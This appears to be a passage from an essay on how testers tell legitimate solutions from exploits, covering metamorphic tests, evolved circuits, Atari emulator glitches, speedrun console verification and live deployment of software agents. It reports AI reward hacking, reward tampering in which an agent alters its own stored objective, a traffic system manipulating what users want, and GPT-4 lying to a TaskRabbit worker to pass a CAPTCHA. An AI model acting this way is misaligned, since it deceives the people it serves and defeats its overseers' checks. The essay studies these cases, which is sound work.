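Here r_in is a relation between the inputs, and r_out is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. A program that violates the relation is wrong, but a wrong program can also satisfy it. For example, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy the sine relation. Each relation is therefore a partial specification, and *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) cites recent work that uses such relations explicitly as specifications.

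Gross and colleagues apply the method to trained policies, including one that lands a spaceship. If a tester doubles the gravity, the policy should use more thrust. This test requires a particular change in behaviour, whereas the environment test usually checks only whether a strategy still works. The walker's team could use both kinds of test, requiring the walker to keep most of its speed after the contact repair and to take shorter steps on a slippery floor.

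A relation also needs conditions that specify when it holds. Segura and colleagues suggest checking a route-finding program by swapping the start and the destination, which should leave the length of the shortest route unchanged. This is true only if every road can be travelled in both directions and is the same length each way. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes more generally that a plausible change can be invalid for inputs that break an unstated condition. In the spaceship example, if the doubled gravity exceeded what the engine could counteract, no agent could land safely, so a crash would not count against the policy.

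Testers accept that these relations come from people. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the technique in a 1998 report reissued as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), wrote that it generally requires knowledge of the problem domain. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) reports that testers still usually identify and select relations by hand, which requires a deep understanding of the program. They treat the relations as something they put into a test, so they have no reason to claim that the test discovered them.

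### When ignoring a change is the mistake

A tester can go wrong by requiring a policy to withstand all small changes instead of judging each one, as research on image classifiers shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that other researchers had built to keep their answer when someone slightly altered a picture of a handwritten digit. But a small alteration can change which digit the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers that were too resistant to change still labelled it a 3.

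One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test pictures, its answer would be correct and would stay the same if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers used an automatic method to alter 100 pictures within that limit and asked people to label the results. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the altered pictures, but agreed with the people on 63%. On 50 pictures that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong behavior, because it was based on the assumption that no change within the limit could alter the right answer.

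When an automatic alteration changed how people labelled a picture, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five classifiers built to resist various kinds of change.

The same mistake is possible with a robot. Suppose a walking robot passes if it maintains 1.5 metres a second in every altered environment, and one environment puts a person in its path. The robot would then fail if it stopped for the person and pass if it ignored them.

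Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as solving the whole classification task. If a measure always placed two pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits, anyone with one labelled example of each digit could classify every new picture perfectly by finding the closest example. Similarly, a family of environments that every legitimate strategy passed and every exploit failed would itself be a complete definition of an exploit.

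Their partial remedy is to use prior knowledge about what should not matter. They trained classifiers on digits they had also rotated and shifted slightly, and these classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered pictures, but those trained to resist large changes in brightness still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

### Measurements, working conditions and public rules

A complete family may be impossible to state, but a partial one can still be easy. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a cat, which is almost impossible to define completely, although anyone can say that a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. The walker's team can likewise say that contact with the floor must not create energy, even if it has no formula for good walking. The best practical defence of the test is that designers, who do have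 to supply the intent, need to supply only a small part of it at a time. An exploit that doesn't involve any of the stated parts will still pass.

Designers can also base some of these decisions on measurements. Suppose the friction of the floors where the walker will work is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The range from 0.6 to 0.8 covers about 95% of floors, and the ordinary gait, which needs friction above 0.55, passes. A team that wants to cover nearly every floor might test from 0.5 to 0.9. The gait would then fail at the lower end, although only about one floor in 740 has friction below 0.55. The team still has to decide how much risk to accept and which properties to measure, and no measurement of friction can determine whether sliding on the hips is acceptable.

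The conditions in which a system will be used settle more of these choices. No real floor has the simulator's contact error, so a team whose robot will work on real floors has a reason to remove the error that doesn't depend on how stamping looks. If the building has a step at every doorway and the sliding humanoid can't climb it, the team can reject the slide for the same kind of reason. This makes the test much less circular for physical flaws, at least if the physical world is the right standard. But people also choose where a system is used and can change those places, so an owner could replace the steps with ramps and the slide would pass again.

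Public rules don't remove the judgement, but they let other people inspect it. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested programs that check whether a language model's mathematical answer matches a reference answer. Xin sorted 43 kinds of change to an answer into three classes:

- **Changes that preserve the meaning**, such as adding a full stop. The checker should still accept the answer.
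- **Changes that alter the meaning**, such as adding 1 to the number. The checker should reject the answer.
- **Changes whose status depends on what the checker claims to handle**, such as adding units. Xin reported these results separately and didn't count them as faults.

Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the correct answers that had changed only in form. One of them also accepted every answer that was wrong by 1 when the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it tolerated errors of one part in 10,000. That tolerance is a numerical case of excessive invariance. Xin says that deciding what each checker should handle is a judgement call, and published the decisions so that others could contest them.

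A robot team could adopt the third class. If the team's rules didn't mention posture, it could report that the humanoid slides on its hips and record neither a pass nor a failure.

### Choosing the family before seeing the strategy

Fixing the family in advance prevents testers from choosing changes to get the verdict they want, though it doesn't make the family more correct. With the earlier invented survival rates of 80% for legitimate strategies and 20% for exploits, failing one family picked beforehand divides the odds of legitimacy by 4. Suppose a team dislikes a gait, tries five families and reports only one that the gait failed. If the five results are independent within each kind of strategy, about 67% of legitimate strategies will fail at least one family, and so will nearly all exploits. The reported failure should then divide the odds by only about 1.5. The team can avoid this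 problem by reporting all five results.

The drawback of choosing the changes in advance is that designers don't always know what they want until they see something they don't want. Batra and colleagues thought a contact time of zero was impossible, so they probably wouldn't have written a rule about it. The hip slide might have passed tests under a preselected set of friction and mass changes, and the team might still have been right to reject it as a way of walking.

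Teams can openly add requirements later, as Singh did with the score for following commands in the study of learned simulators. A team that restores the height rule after seeing the hip slide can report that the slide passed the original tests but broke a new requirement. The height rule will be a requirement from the start for the next humanoid the team trains.

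## Whether the physical world is the right standard of comparison

Robot teams often use the physical world as their reference environment because no designer wrote it. When results differ between two environments, the teams accept the result from the reference environment as final.

### The case for a real floor

Suppose the invented walker's stamping works in one simulator and fails in another. The error could be in either program. But both programs are meant to model a real floor, so if either one's result differs from what happens on that floor, the program is wrong. A real floor can be dusty or uneven, but it can't add energy to a footstep because of a programming mistake.

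The robot also has to walk on real floors, so a team loses little by rejecting a good gait that failed on a real floor, since it couldn't have used that gait without more work. The team would lose more by rejecting a good gait that failed only after an unrealistic change to a simulator, because that gait might have worked on the robot.

Testing on a real floor also limits how much the testers' preferences can shape the result. A team that dislikes the humanoid's hip slide can restore a height rule in its simulator, but it can't change how hips slide on concrete. The team still chooses the building, so its intent still partly shapes the test.

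These arguments suit the walker because its task is physical and its exploit depends on an inaccuracy in the simulated physics. Many other tasks are not physical, and many exploits do not depend on such an inaccuracy.

### A circuit that borrowed its signal

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an exploit that evolved entirely on real hardware. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, running at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rhythm. Here evolution had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the board, measured its output and scored it:

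score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements, so their ratio rewarded a steady frequency. An output at 60 cycles a second or below scored only a. The first term rewarded any output, even noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and evolution would otherwise have had little to select at first.

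Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the board's metal tracks as an aerial. The scoring formula did not depend on the signal's source, and the radio signals were stable enough during the 20 measurements to score well. Those measurements took only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

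This exploit already worked on real hardware. Bird and Layzell don't report trying the circuits in another room. A circuit like this would have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers, so its score should have dropped, but it might have worked again in a room with similar computers. The real world contains many possible test environments, so someone still has to choose which to use.

Changing rooms would also have been a poor test, because it could have stopped a real oscillator as easily as a radio. The real oscillators were sensitive to both their parts and their surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because current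 flowed through it. Switching off only the nearby computers would have distinguished radios from real oscillators much better.

Dharna and colleagues point out that this kind of cheating was possible only in a physical medium. A circuit simulator would have contained no radio signals unless a programmer had added them, so moving the radio from hardware into a simulator would have exposed it. But Bird and Layzell also simulated an oscillator, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, and it failed to oscillate. So failure in a simulator would have been weak evidence against any of these circuits.

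The researchers were interested in how evolution produces new senses, so they didn't treat the radio only as a failure. They presented the circuit as the second device to have built its own sensor in a way comparable to nature.

### False assumptions about deployed systems

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant even to systems that work in the real world, because a bug is just one example of the underlying problem, a false assumption by the designer. They describe a simulated robot that had to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics.

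Designers can make the same mistake about a deployed system. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic management system whose designers assume that the software routing the traffic has no bugs or security holes. A capable enough agent might find one and use it. Designers rarely state such assumptions because they usually never thought of the detail. Krakovna and colleagues expect these mistakes to become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

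The traffic system is hypothetical, but the evolved radio is a real case of the same mistake, because it was scored on the assumption that any steady signal came from the circuit itself. The laws of physics contain no programming errors, so a real floor is still a good check on simulated contact. But a deployed system also includes software, sensors and people, and its designers can be wrong about any of them.

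Moving an agent from a simulator to the real world can add exploits as well as remove them. An agent usually can't alter its own objective in a sealed simulator, but it may be able to in deployment, where the objective is stored somewhere physical, such as a computer's memory or the minds of the people the system serves. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering.

### When the rules are the standard

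Some tasks have no physical target. The rules define chess, and a wooden board is just a convenient way to play it, so a chess program isn't an imperfect copy of the board. If a program let pawns move backwards, anyone could show the error by reading the rules. Moving the game to a wooden board would expose the error only if someone enforced the rules.

AlphaGo's Move 37 can also be judged by the rules of Go. The move was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to play on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move broke a convention but no rule, and it helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what its designers wanted.

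A video game rarely has a complete set of written rules outside its program. Players learn what is possible by playing, so the released program is the natural standard of comparison. But a game may have several released versions, and a researcher may run it on an emulator, a program that imitates the original console.

### The blinking platforms in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play the version for the Atari 2600, a home console. At each step, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each and combined the changes from the best 50.

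One network learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life, and the network kept repeating this. Another network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the second level.

The researchers didn't know why this happened, and it didn't happen reliably. In 22 of the 30 test games, which had slightly different starts, the final score was low. The average over all 30 was about 263,000 points, while the other two training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

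Players in a forum thread, *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), wondered whether the emulator was at fault. One identified it as an old version of Stella, a well-known Atari emulator. Another reported reproducing the bug on a real console within a month. A third recognized the bug from years of playing, but had always died before benefiting from it, and also described a trick almost identical to luring the enemy off the pyramid. BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human was believed to have found either trick, which conflicts with that player's memories.

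According to the Atari Compendium, a guide to the console's games, repeating the network's exact moves on a real console or in Stella doesn't trigger the bug, and the next round soon begins as normal. The bug does appear if the player pauses briefly before the first jump after completing the level. The flaw is in the game's program, but triggering it on a console takes slightly different timing. A tester who replayed only the recorded moves on a console could have wrongly blamed the researchers' emulator.

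The original arcade machine may behave differently, because the Atari game is a separate program written for much simpler hardware. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, told BBC News that the behaviour didn't look right and probably wouldn't occur there. This is an informed opinion rather than a test result, and Davis didn't know the Atari code.

Whether the solution is an exploit therefore depends on which game matters. Someone measuring skill at the arcade game would consider the blinking platforms an error in the copy, while someone who wants a high score on the Atari 2600 would consider them part of the game. Comparison with the physical world can't settle the disagreement, because the console and the arcade machine are both real.

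### Replaying speedruns on real consoles

Makers of tool-assisted speedruns have a lot of practice telling emulator errors from errors in a game. They build a run slowly in an emulator, often choosing the buttons for each frame, to finish a game faster than any human could. The finished run is a list of button presses. In console verification, a device feeds this list into a real console. According to TASVideos, a website that publishes such runs, the main purpose is to check that a run made in an emulator works on the original system.

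This is close to a frozen-policy test with the console as the reference environment. The first three rows of this table come from Alyosha's forum thread *Console De-Verified*, which collects runs that behaved differently on consoles.

| Game | In the emulator | On a console | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wario Land II | The player leaves the level's normal bounds and completes it | The level doesn't finish | The emulator mishandles the exact timing of reads from video memory |
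| Daiku no Gen-san | The player doesn't finish the level | The player finishes it | The emulator gets the timing of moving graphics slightly wrong |
| The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons | The hero walks over a pit | The hero falls in | Some memory held different values at the start |
| Super Mario World | The player takes control of the program | The same | Flaws in the game itself |

The Wario Land II run depended on an emulator error, though there is no sign that its maker knew this. In Daiku no Gen-san, the emulator made the opposite mistake and rejected moves that worked on the real machine. In the Zelda run, a sequence failed on the console because of how the console's memory was set up. Some games take their random numbers from memory that the console hasn't initialized. The contents of this memory can differ between two consoles, or on one console depending on which game someone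 played before. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario To Play Pong And Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* adds that small differences in consoles' timing crystals can desynchronize a replay.

So a console isn't one fixed environment either. The replays are especially fragile because, like the memorized Atari sequences that sticky actions disrupted, they don't react to what happens in the game. If a replay goes wrong after one late frame, its trick may still work on that console with new timing.

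One contributor to the thread argued that when a console and an emulator behave differently, the console should be treated as correct. Another replied that TASVideos forbids runs that exploit emulator errors, which is different from requiring every run to match a console frame by frame. The site's rules support the second position. They ban techniques possible only because of an emulation error but don't require console verification.

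The fourth row of the table shows that a run can work on a real console without being fair play. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) describes a run of Super Mario World that arranges objects in the game so that a glitch makes the console treat button presses as program instructions. After about 100 seconds of preparation, the run could send in up to 48 bytes of new instructions per frame, or nearly 3 kilobytes a second. It then ran its maker's own program instead of finishing the game. The run worked on a real console at a speedrunning event, but few game designers would accept it as a way to play.

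The speedrunners handle fairness separately. TASVideos accepts many glitches in the games themselves, and lets players choose an older release for a glitch that a later one fixed. It sorts runs into categories with different rules. Players in a "glitchless" run must avoid all known glitches, while those seeking the fastest completion may rewrite the game's program. In the score category, players may not use endless scoring loops that delay finishing the game. A player who used the blinking platforms to collect points indefinitely would break that rule, even on an original console.

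### Live deployment of software agents

For an agent that writes code or answers customers, the closest equivalent of a real floor is live deployment, where it does real work on its users' systems. This has some of the same advantages. A coding agent that looks up a project's future fix in a leaked benchmark would find nothing in a live project, because nobody has written the fix yet. Dan and colleagues found forged software components that worked on the grader's machine but failed on a clean one, and these would presumably fail on a customer's machine too.

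Real work can also expose an exploit because later steps depend on earlier ones. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make an item, such as a crafting table, appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it. Without a working crafting table, the agent couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, the next tool it needed. A fresh copy of the game would have had the same glitch, so switching to one wouldn't have exposed the exploit, but asking the agent to use the table would have.

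But live deployment differs from physics. People write the software, change it and sometimes repair it after an incident. The agent's success may still depend on a rating or an automatic check. Users also respond to what the agent tells them, so it may succeed by misleading them.

An early safety evaluation of GPT-4, retold by Dharna and colleagues, shows how an unacceptable method can work in the real world. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. Researchers suggested hiring someone on the website TaskRabbit and supplied an account, and one of them operated the browser. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model came up with the lie itself, but people arranged most of the rest. Newer models can browse the web without such help.

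The website and the worker were both real, and the method worked. A tester who checked only whether it still worked outside the laboratory would not have flagged it as an exploit.

### The place where the result is wanted

These cases support the view that a solution should be judged in the environment where someone wants the result, which is not always the physical world. That environment is a set of real floors for the walker, the rules for chess, and the released game for an Atari high score. A customer who needed an oscillator for many different rooms should reject the evolved radio, but a researcher studying new kinds of sensor could keep it in the laboratory where it evolved.

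This view explains why people with different purposes can judge the same behaviour differently without disagreeing about any fact. It also explains why the physical world seems so authoritative in robotics, where people nearly always want the result in the physical world.

One objection to this standard is that some exploits work in the physical world and are still wrong. GPT-4's lie worked on the live web. A robot that fools its own sensor can do so in the building where it works. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that could earn a high reward either by giving people useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes what people want.

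Suppose that half of a system's users want a short trip and half want a long one, and that 95% of short trips and 60% of long trips leave the user satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 77.5%. If the system persuades half of the long-trip users to go somewhere nearer, satisfaction rises to about 86%, although no journey has become faster. The improvement would appear in live use, with real roads and people.

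A defender of the first view can answer that the designers wanted people to reach the places they had in mind, so the system didn't deliver the result. That answer works for the nudging, where the satisfaction score missed part of the goal. It works less well for the lie, because the solved puzzle was the result the evaluation required, and the objection is to how the system got it. The defender could add honesty to the description of the result, but that would be a new requirement, which no choice of environment would have supplied.

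The counter-view has the opposite weakness, since it explains why people object to lying and manipulation wherever they occur, but not why the walker's stamping is useless to a robot team and harmless to an animator. The two kinds of problem also need different tests. The robot team can put its walker on a real floor, but the traffic designers would have to record where people wanted to go before the system made any suggestions, then check how many went there.
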